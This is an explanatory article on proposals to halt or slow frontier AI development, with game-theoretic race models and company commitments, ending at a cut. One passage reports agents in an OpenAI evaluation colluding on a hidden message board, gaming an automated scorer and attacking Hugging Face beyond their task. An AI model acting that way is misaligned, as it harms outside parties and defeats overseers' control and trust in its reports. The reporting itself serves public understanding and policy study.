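# How the Building of AGI and Superintelligence Could Be Halted: Company Restraint, Government Intervention and International Agreement

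## What would be stopped, and who is building it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. A small number of companies, most of them American, are trying to build both. Since 2023 a growing number of scientists, public figures and employees of those companies have called for the work to stop or slow down. Some want governments to jointly enforce a ban on superintelligence. Others want a delay of some months, or a rule against letting AI design its own successors too quickly. All of these proposals are difficult to carry out because a company or country that stops alone may only hand its place to a competitor.

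The proposals target only frontier developers, the companies or state projects that train the most capable models of their time. They would leave existing chatbots and translation tools alone. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute open letter that first brought the idea to wide notice, says it is not calling for "a pause on AI development in general".

### AGI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

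Definitions of AGI differ. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, defines it as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Around the release of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in 2026, some of the company's leaders and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, spoke openly of AGI arriving. If they are right, a rule against building AGI would come too late, which is one reason to set the limit at superintelligence instead. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

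Recursive self-improvement is the process by which AI systems design and train their own successors. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reserves the term for a system that does this with full autonomy, and says that no such system exists yet. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses it for everything from AI that helps human researchers to AI that does all the work. By Ord's definition recursive self-improvement is already under way, so a law against it would forbid what the leading companies do every day, whereas a law that used Anthropic's definition would forbid something that has not happened yet.

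### Ban, pause, pacing, speed limit and conditional stop

People who say they want to "stop AI" may mean any of several quite different measures.

A ban forbids building AI above an agreed limit and has no set end date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes one in detail. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of AI training and outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence, while people would keep access to current, safe applications.

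A pause, or moratorium, also stops work above a line, but only temporarily. Which work it covers matters a good deal, because a company that stops releasing models can go on training stronger ones and using them in-house. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that studies the course of AI, therefore recommends that a government-ordered pause cover internal models too.

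Pacing slows the growth of AI capability but "does not mean halting model training", as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The word became common that year, largely through Amodei, who uses it to mean that companies take enough time to make each model safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) compares pacing to flattening a curve and complains that hardly anyone has said how to do it. Leicht's options include putting fewer resources into AI development and requiring developers to meet a safety standard before they continue.

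A speed limit is a required wait before developers may use AI to build the next AI, or a cap on how fast they may do so. Anthropic adopted a short wait in November 2026. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026) reported in *AI*. Writers use this term differently too. Amodei lists speed limits and pacing as separate principles, while Leicht treats a speed limit as one form of pacing and uses the term for any cap on how much progress developers may make at a time.

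A conditional stop lets work continue until a test result triggers a halt, for example a finding that a model can escape its test environment. Somebody must therefore show that the model is dangerous before work stops, whereas the safety standard that Leicht describes makes a developer wait until it has shown that its model is safe. *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) objects that under a conditional stop, companies would experiment until the danger was plain and only then think about stopping, when it would be too late.

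The measures differ widely. For example, suppose a company finishes training model A on 1 March and plans to start training a stronger model, B, on 1 April.

| Measure | Effect on model B |
|---|---|
| Ban on AI more capable than A | The company may not train B unless governments lift the ban |
| Six-month pause from 1 April | Training starts on 1 October |
| Pacing by a limit on chips | Training starts on 1 April and takes, say, twice as long |
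| Speed limit of 60 days | Training may start on 1 April, but staff must work on B without A's help until 30 April |
| Conditional stop | Training starts on 1 April and ends if B fails an agreed test |

Whether the milder measures are enough depends on how much developers would learn in the extra time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Slowing from 90 km/h to 50 does not help a driver who has no idea where the edge is, he argues, and the only sensible thing is to stop. The comparison is strong if the driver learns nothing on the way. Amodei argues that developers would learn a lot, because current models are finally capable enough to show how AI goes wrong, and that even a year or two of extra study could greatly reduce the risk. Neither has a measurement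 of how much safety research a year yields, and much of the dispute between pacing and stopping depends on that unknown.

### What frontier training needs, and who can afford it

Training a model means running an enormous calculation over text and other data, which gradually adjusts the numbers (called parameters) that determine the model's behaviour. The amount of calculation is called compute, and engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Compute comes from specialised chips, which companies link together in very large numbers in data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Anthropic says that chip production, the expansion of power grids and the capacity of the links between chips could slow progress. Developers also need researchers who can find better methods, and sums of money that few organisations can raise. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum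 grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the construction of AI infrastructure the most expensive infrastructure bet in history and estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI.

Chips, buildings and power lines are physical objects that inspectors can count, so most proposals for a stop begin with them, often by limiting compute. Methods are harder to control because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, and a published idea cannot be recalled. The same is true of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

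The best-known frontier developers in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. China is the other leading country. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish strong open-weight models, which Axios reports are closing the gap with American models. A halt that excluded either country would leave at least one capable developer free to continue.

AI is progressing quickly. One common measure is the length of the software tasks a model can complete at least half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of twelve hours. The last step was an eightfold increase, or a doubling every four months, compared with every seven months in the earlier trend.

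AI now also does much of the work of building AI. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. People still do most of the choosing of what to work on, but their advantage there is shrinking. Anthropic took 129 moments at which its researchers had steered a session in the wrong direction and asked models what they would have done next. Its best model of November 2025 made a better suggestion than the researcher 51% of the time, and its best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better in only about a fifth of cases. OpenAI announced in 2026 that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". Because each model helps to produce the next, there may be less time to organise a stop than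 the past speed of progress suggests.

### Reasons for and against stopping

The most serious reason for a stop is that people could lose control of AI. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that a system more capable than its developers pursues the goals they intended, a problem known as alignment. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

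Misuse is a separate worry from misalignment, because a model that does exactly what its user asks can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Some people fear that AI will concentrate extreme power in the hands of a few unelected people. Many supporters of a slowdown argue that society needs time to decide what it wants. Leicht points out that legislators cannot keep up if passing a bill takes longer than a generation of models lasts.

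Opponents answer that delay would also harm people. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes of a father who died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. The other main objection is that rivals would keep going. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Anthropic similarly argues that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

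The objections are stronger against stopping today than against gaining the ability to stop. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* defends gaining that ability, which it calls "building the brakes", and finds the case for it quite strong even after accounting for delayed benefits. Someone who thinks current models are harmless can still want the ability to stop in place before a more dangerous model is built.

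### How the calls to stop grew

The letter of 22 March 2023 asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, but no company paused. A year later, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, wrote that "if anything they have sped up."

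Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credited the letter with making deep fears about AI respectable, while the White House was collecting voluntary safety commitments and Britain was preparing a summit on frontier AI. The investor Reid Hoffman thought the letter had also done harm by damaging its signatories' credibility with the developers they had to persuade. Amodei still holds that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

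The institute's next large appeal dropped the six-month limit. The Statement on Superintelligence, which Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it "will be done safely and ..." and "strong public buy-in". The signatories range from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to the political strategist Steve Bannon, and include five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. The statement's website shows 71,390 signatures, and the institute's main site shows 134,015. Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement does not specify who would judge whether the conditions are met, and it names no amount of compute or existing model as the limit.

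In June 2026 Anthropic, a frontier developer, wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or briefly pausing frontier development, and that it expected to slow or pause its own work if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A credible pause, it wrote, would require several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to check on the others, with agreement beforehand on what starts the pause, what ends it and who rules on disputes. Anthropic argued that one company could pause at once, but that this would mostly change which company was in the lead. The verification systems the offer depended on did not exist.

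The fear of losing control gained a concrete example the following month, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by running their own commands, and intended each to work in isolation. Two staff members of the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. Between 8 and 13 July they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets.

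Through an oversight, many of the agents had tasks with no solution. They worked together on ways to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, and this effort led to the attack. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment but took part anyway. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most agents already had the answer that the scorer accepted, so the attack gained them nothing.

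OpenAI was slow to see any of this. One of its teams had noticed an agent using such a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp its significance. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Such delays are a problem for a conditional stop, which works only if somebody notices the trigger. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed some of its frontier training runs. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over computers across the internet. This forecast goes well beyond what METR found, although the investigation does document the behaviour on which it rests.

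By the end of July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to support an international means of slowing development. Amodei endorsed pacing in September, citing the incident and the speed at which AI had begun to improve AI. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", chiefly because he thinks authoritarian states must not get to powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower work, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States should pause as soon as possible and use the pause to seek a deal with China.

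## Why no company or country stops alone

The disagreement between Amodei and Lifland over a pause depends partly on how rivals would respond. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, and two of its standard games describe quite different obstacles to stopping.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Axios describes the position of the leading AI companies as a "classic prisoner's dilemma". Two mathematicians at the research organisation RAND devised this game in 1950 (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, 2025). In it, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both betray than if both stay silent. A developer in this position would go on racing even if it knew that its rival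 had stopped, so an agreement to stop would fail unless somebody punished cheating.

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each goes after the stag if he trusts the other to do the same, and otherwise settles for a rabbit. Hunting the stag together and hunting rabbits separately are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither hunter gains by switching alone. Writers on AI also call this an assurance game, a trust dilemma or a coordination game. A developer in a stag hunt would prefer to stop if it were confident that its rival would stop too, but it keeps racing because it doubts that the rival will.

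### One example at three levels of risk

An invented example shows how the same two developers can be in either game. Each must choose whether to race towards superintelligence or hold. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and if both hold, each gets 0.5. A catastrophe subtracts 4 from each developer's payoff. The chance of catastrophe is r1 if one developer races and r2 if both do.

A developer that races alone gets 1 with probability 1 − r1 and −4 with probability r1, which averages 1 − 5r1. The developer that holds back averages −4r1, because it gets 0 for losing the race and shares in any catastrophe. If both race, each has an even chance of winning and averages 0.5 − 4.5r2.

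| | Low risk (r1 = 5%, r2 = 8%) | Moderate risk (r1 = 12%, r2 = 15%) | High risk (r1 = 50%, r2 = 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race while the rival holds | 0.75 | 0.40 | −1.50 |
| Both hold | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both race | 0.14 | −0.175 | −2.20 |
| Hold while the rival races | −0.20 | −0.48 | −2.00 |
| Resulting game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Holding is always best |

At low risk, a developer does better by racing, whether its rival holds (0.75 against 0.50) or races (0.14 against −0.20). Both developers therefore race and get 0.14 each, although each would get 0.50 if both held. At moderate risk, racing against a rival that holds yields only 0.40, so a developer that trusts its rival to hold will also hold. At high risk, a developer should hold even if its rival races, because racing too would increase the danger by another ten percentage points.

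The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt once the risk r1 exceeds 10%. Nobody knows the true value of r1, so each developer acts on its own estimate, and which game they play depends on those estimates.

### How much trust, or how large a penalty

In the moderate-risk stag hunt, a developer should hold only if it is at least 75% confident that its rival will hold. The required confidence falls as the danger grows. It would be 26% if r1 were 20% and r2 were 25%. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the same is true of states. The worse a race would be compared with mutual restraint, the less certain each state needs to be that the other will hold, so inspections can work without being perfect.

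A developer in a prisoner's dilemma needs a reason to fear being caught racing, because it gains by racing even if it trusts its rival to hold. Let q be the probability that others detect a developer that races, and F the penalty they then impose, measured in the same units as the payoffs. This reduces the expected payoff from racing by qF. In the low-risk case, racing beats holding by 0.25 when the rival holds and by 0.34 when the rival races. If qF is above 0.25, a developer no longer gains by racing when its rival holds. If qF is above 0.34, holding is best whatever the rival does, and an expected penalty of that size is also enough at the moderate and high levels of risk.

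Detection and punishment can substitute for each other, but only up to a point. With an even chance of detection, the penalty F must exceed 0.5 to meet the lower threshold and 0.68 to meet the higher one. If inspectors catch only one cheat in ten, these figures rise to 2.5 and 3.4, which is more than winning the race is worth. A small expected penalty still helps in a stag hunt, where a qF of 0.10 lowers the confidence a developer needs from 75% to 51%. Wagman (2026) likewise writes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that an agreement must make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that each side does better by complying.

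The penalty must take effect before the cheater wins the race, because a government that already had a superintelligence might ignore sanctions. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could change the payoffs when a state thinks its survival is at stake, so they rely on verification to build confidence instead. Verification is enough in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma states would still be tempted to cheat.

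### Which game the AI race is

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms control arrangement on superintelligence would be very unstable, because each side would be too tempted to break out of it and too afraid that the other would. Hunter Ash argues that nuclear deterrence is a poor precedent. A country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but people who fear AI believe that building a superintelligence is the same as "firing" it. A country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

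*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay that quotes both, disputes Ash's 50%. In its model, a race stops being a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of doom exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the gain from winning and D is the harm from doom. The threshold is 50% only if doom is about as bad as winning is good. If doom is nine times worse, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times worse, 1%. With the payoffs of the worked example, the formula gives 20%. The threshold in that example was 10% because mutual restraint was worth 0.5, whereas the essay counts a world without superintelligence as zero. The more a government values the world as it is, the lower the chance of doom at which it will prefer restraint.

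Abraham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a model in which exactly one of two countries is certain to build AGI. The country that builds it gets A and the other gets B. A country that accelerates against a slower rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to 1 − x, but any acceleration reduces both countries' payoffs by c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a coordination game if it is smaller. Fear of catastrophe is therefore only one way out of the dilemma. Governments could also narrow the gap between A and B, or reduce how much acceleration improves a country's chance of winning. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think the gap may already be smaller than advocates of racing suppose, since it is not obvious that the winner would gain a decisive advantage.

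Katzke and Futerman argue against racing even on the assumption used to justify it, that superintelligence would let the first state to build it overpower all others. A technology that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy a state that lost control of it. A nuclear-armed rival might attack the data centres before the project was complete. Even success would give a handful of people the means to overturn democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China would both prefer mutual restraint, and that each would race only if it thought the other was racing.

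In one illustration, a US government sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it would build. But it would hold off if inspections brought its estimate for China below 10%.

The argument is weakest where it moves from a "non-negligible" danger to a stag hunt. A 5% risk is hardly negligible, yet in the worked example it still leaves a prisoner's dilemma. The step is valid if states want only security, as Katzke and Futerman assume. Winning is then worth no more to a state than mutual restraint, so any risk at all makes it foolish to race against a rival that holds back. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether governments want superintelligence to dominate others or only to avoid being dominated.

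*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, because it treats defeat by a rival as an immediate threat and misalignment as a distant one. Under this formula, a state that pauses alone always becomes less secure, which creates a prisoner's dilemma. However, the formula has no term for a shared catastrophe, so it cannot show whether fear of one would change the game. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also starts from a prisoner's dilemma, in which the United States and China each do best by sabotaging the other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes worsens the outcome. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds existential risks that build up over time.

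The most detailed attempt to map the possibilities comes from Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. They then vary the gap between two states, the advantage of winning, the cost of losing control and the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Four outcomes are possible:

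- Both states race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe.
- Both would pause if they trusted each other, as in a stag hunt.
- The leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.
- Both pause regardless.

For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty, Roussel and colleagues' formulas give a stag hunt when a catastrophe is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Below that range both states race, and above it both pause. With twice the uncertainty, the range runs from about 0.8 to 2.2, so restraint becomes easier when neither state is sure that racing would succeed. They think the room for a moratorium is limited but growing, as governments and the public take the danger more seriously. The 15% is a rough reading of expert surveys, which they acknowledge are very uncertain.

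### Why a shared catastrophe may fail to deter

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race has begun, even an enormous catastrophe may not slow it. In the paper's worked example, the rival is already racing, and a second racer would add nothing to the risk of catastrophe, r. The expected payoff is −4r for holding back and 0.5(1 − r) − 4r for joining. Because the catastrophe term is the same in both, joining is better even if the loss from a catastrophe is 4,000 instead of 4.

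In a related model from *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), the damage an unsafe AGI would do has no effect on when labs rush to deploy. An AGI system is worth V, costs I to deploy and is safe with probability π. An unsafe one does damage D to everyone. If a follower gets a share S of the value, labs rush to deploy once V reaches I/((1 − 2S)π). The leader breaks even only when V reaches (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which does depend on D.

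As an example with invented numbers, let I be 1, π be 80%, the damage D be 10 and the follower's share S be 10%. Labs then rush to deploy once the prize is worth about 1.6, although deploying brings an expected loss until it is worth about 4.2. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region" and shows that it widens as the damage grows. Sharing the prize more evenly closes the range, and in this example both thresholds reach 6.25 when the follower's share is 40%. Tan's other remedy is to make developers legally liable for the harm, so that the loss from an unsafe system no longer falls equally on everyone.

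Tan disagrees with Abraham and colleagues less than it seems, because they consider different situations. Abraham and colleagues ask whether two countries would start a race, while Tan assumes that the rival is already racing and will not respond to restraint. The cancellation also fails if a second racer adds enough danger, as in the high-risk column of the table. Tan predicts that disasters short of extinction will not slow developers down. OpenAI's delay of some training runs after the Hugging Face incident is weak evidence against this, though the company stayed in the race.

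*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models competitors that respond to each other, and its results are more hopeful. Two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety advances at a steady rate below full speed. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves, which means the leader gets a certain distance ahead of safety and then waits until either safety or its rival catches up. They race if the risk is low, may settle into either pattern if it is moderate, and can sustain only pacing if it is high.

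These firms care only about their own profits and have no government to restrain them, so the result challenges the idea that companies can never slow down on their own. But the result depends on assumptions that may not hold for real companies. The firms must be able to see each other's progress. Safety must also improve at the same rate whether or not they pause, whereas Amodei expects researchers to learn more from more capable models.

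### Rivals, information and safer technology

More competitors usually make a race more dangerous, and more information can too, though this is less obvious. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how many safety precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, and the team with the highest score for skill minus precautions wins. The chance of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions.

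The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster and the range of skill is twice the maximum a team can gain by abandoning safety.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's skill | 42% | 67% |

A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay in front, but has less reason to if it doesn't know its position. However, when teams are less hostile and skill matters little, full information can be safer than private information, where each team knows only its own skill. Under private information, extra teams reduce the danger if skill matters a great deal, because the winner is then likely to be a strong team that had no need to cut precautions.

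Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If firms can hide their internal models for a time, a firm that breaks an informal understanding can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong's result differs because the teams in that model make one choice and cannot respond to each other. Openness probably helps competitors that can respond to a breach, but hurts if its only effect is that the second-placed team learns how close it is to winning.

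Safety research can also backfire. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that must decide whether to deploy a risky technology before they have learned to use it safely. When the states are avoiding the riskiest versions, making those versions safer may tempt them to go ahead, which reduces or even reverses the benefit. In the worked example, suppose that better safety methods cut the risk from the moderate level to the low one. Two developers that had been holding, and so faced no risk, would now both race and face an 8% chance of catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, faster progress in safety research makes waiting more attractive.

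The laggard's position matters too. Stafford and colleagues find that a laggard will usually not cut corners on safety if it is far behind or only moderately hostile. A hostile laggard close to the leader is more dangerous, because cutting corners gives it a chance to win, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, find the pressure to race strongest when two states are level. Given this disagreement, nobody can safely assume that holding a rival back, or letting it draw level, will reduce the pressure to race. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, instead suggest a deal in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and the laggard gives up the dangerous technology. Under some conditions, neither side gains by breaking such a deal.

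### What the simple models leave out

Most of these models have two players, but a real stop would need more. Suppose, in the moderate-risk stag hunt, that a developer has three rivals and is 90% sure that each will stop. If the rivals decide independently, the chance that all three stop is 73%, just below the 75% the developer needs. Each additional developer lowers the chance further, which is a reason to begin with a few companies and countries, provided that no one outside the group is close behind.

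Real developers also make their choices repeatedly, which can help because a developer that expects to meet its rival many times may hold back for fear of later retaliation. Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI undermines this incentive, since its arrival ends the game. In their model, countries that stick to one strategy will cooperate only if going slowly earns enough in the meantime to outweigh the chance of a decisive win. This condition gets harder to meet as AGI gets closer. By their formula, the interim earnings must be about 19 times as large when AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in the next round as when it has a 5% chance. The condition may be hard to meet even early on, because companies with better models usually earn more.

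Governments, too, are made up of people with their own interests. Roussel and colleagues note that an American president faces an election every four years and may prefer short-term gains to the country's long-term interest. Axios reports that a third of American wealth is in shares whose value depends on expectations about AI, so a government that stopped AI development might lose votes long before anyone could see the benefit.

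One developer's confidence that the risk is low can be enough to start a race, even if its rival is worried. Suppose developer A believes the moderate-risk figures and developer B believes the low-risk ones. B will race whatever A does. If A knows this, it will race too, because racing gives it −0.175 and holding back gives it −0.48. A would have held back if B had shared its fears. Persuading the more optimistic developer of the risk may therefore do more good than further alarming the worried one.

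Finally, decision-makers may gain or lose differently from the people they represent. One commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* observes that getting superintelligence quickly could allow an individual leader to live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. Suppose winning is worth 3 to such a leader, and holding is still worth 0.5 because the benefits would come too late. Against a rival that holds, the leader would then race unless r1 exceeded about 36%, compared with 10% in the original example.

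### Companies and states

A company that loses to its rivals may go bankrupt, but a state that loses may fear for its independence. Agreements between states are also harder to enforce, because a government can penalize every company in its territory, while no authority stands above the United States and China. Wagman therefore regards international agreement as by far the hardest part, and thinks it may determine whether restraint within and among companies can work.

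A company may also count less of the harm. Suppose it counts a catastrophe only as the loss of its own business, worth −1. Even if its rival held, it would race until r1 exceeded 25%. At a risk of 12%, two governments could therefore be in a stag hunt while the companies they oversee remain in a prisoner's dilemma. This is a strong argument for a legal limit, since the companies would keep racing at a risk their own governments would rather avoid. Fudenberg and Koh likewise note that pacing would be easier if firms took account of losses to society.

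A race between states also carries the danger that they will attack each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war.

### Whether the race is partly imagined

Some people doubt that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2026 chapter on the rhetoric and reality of the race, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites, is titled "The most dangerous fiction". Some evidence supports this doubt. Abraham and colleagues cite signs that the United States concentrates on building frontier models, while China may care more about spreading AI through its economy. Katzke and Futerman wrote in late 2024 that most American politicians wanted a general technological lead over China, which does not require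 a race to superintelligence.

Others reply that some Chinese developers do aim to build superintelligence. Shortly after the Statement on Superintelligence came out, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed to Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive. According to Roussel and colleagues, Wu had announced a plan to reach superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. That is enough to worry an American government, although one company's plan does not prove that the Chinese state is racing to build superintelligence.

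A developer's mistaken belief that its rival will race can also start a race. In the moderate-risk stag hunt, a developer that is only 70% sure its rival will hold back will race, even if the rival intended to hold back. The rival then has good reason to race too. Better information could prevent this in a stag hunt, but not in the low-risk prisoner's dilemma, where a developer would race even if it knew its rival was holding back.

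## What companies can agree among themselves

Companies can try to slow down without waiting for a government. A developer can hold back one of its own models or publish in advance the conditions under which it will stop. It can also agree with its rivals that all of them will pause when one finds a danger, or that none will advance faster than a set rate. Agreements with rivals would do more to slow the whole industry but are more likely to break American competition law, and no group of frontier developers has made one so far.

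### Holding back a model

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). A month earlier, OpenAI had said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns (Berkowitz, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026).

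Outsiders could see that OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra, but they had to rely on the company's account of the test results and could not see what it did with the model internally. The commercial cost was probably modest, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a developer's published promise to stop, or to add safeguards, if a test gives a certain result. Anthropic published the best-known example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did, because less careful developers might carry on.

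Amodei still says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. This is weaker than the original promise, because outsiders can check a test result but not what a company's leaders believe.

OpenAI has similarly pledged to pause development until it has better controls if risk reaches the level its safety policy defines as "critical". After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, several outside experts thought the company might have crossed that threshold (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). At the end of July, OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. Such a commitment has no effect until the developer decides that the condition has been met, and the developer has a strong interest in deciding that it hasn't.

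### Coordinated pausing

A developer that pauses alone after an honest test result may lose its lead. The most developed proposal for avoiding this comes from Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside organisations test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or developing biological weapons.
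2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying that model and similar ones. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the result and do the same with their own similar models. The news can come from the developer, a public announcement or a third party, such as an auditor that they share.
4. The developer isolates the model, protects it from theft, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
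5. Developers resume work only when they have met agreed safety thresholds.

Suppose company A's model fails a biological weapons test and A needs three months to fix it. If A pauses alone, its rival B gains three months. Under the scheme, B also stops work on any similar model, so A loses much less by reporting the failure.

But B now has a reason to argue that its model is not similar. Alaga and Schuett suggest comparing models' architecture, size, training data or compute, but don't settle on a measure. They also set no threshold for failure, though they want one high enough that pauses are rare but not so high that a dangerous model passes.

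By default, the scheme relies on goodwill. Developers could strengthen it by protecting whistleblowers, letting an auditor read documents and interview employees, or signing contracts that make them liable if they skip a test. They would also have to stop releasing the weights of frontier models.

In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that AGI developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but it is hard to decide how dangerous those capabilities must be to justify a pause.

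### Calls for a common pace

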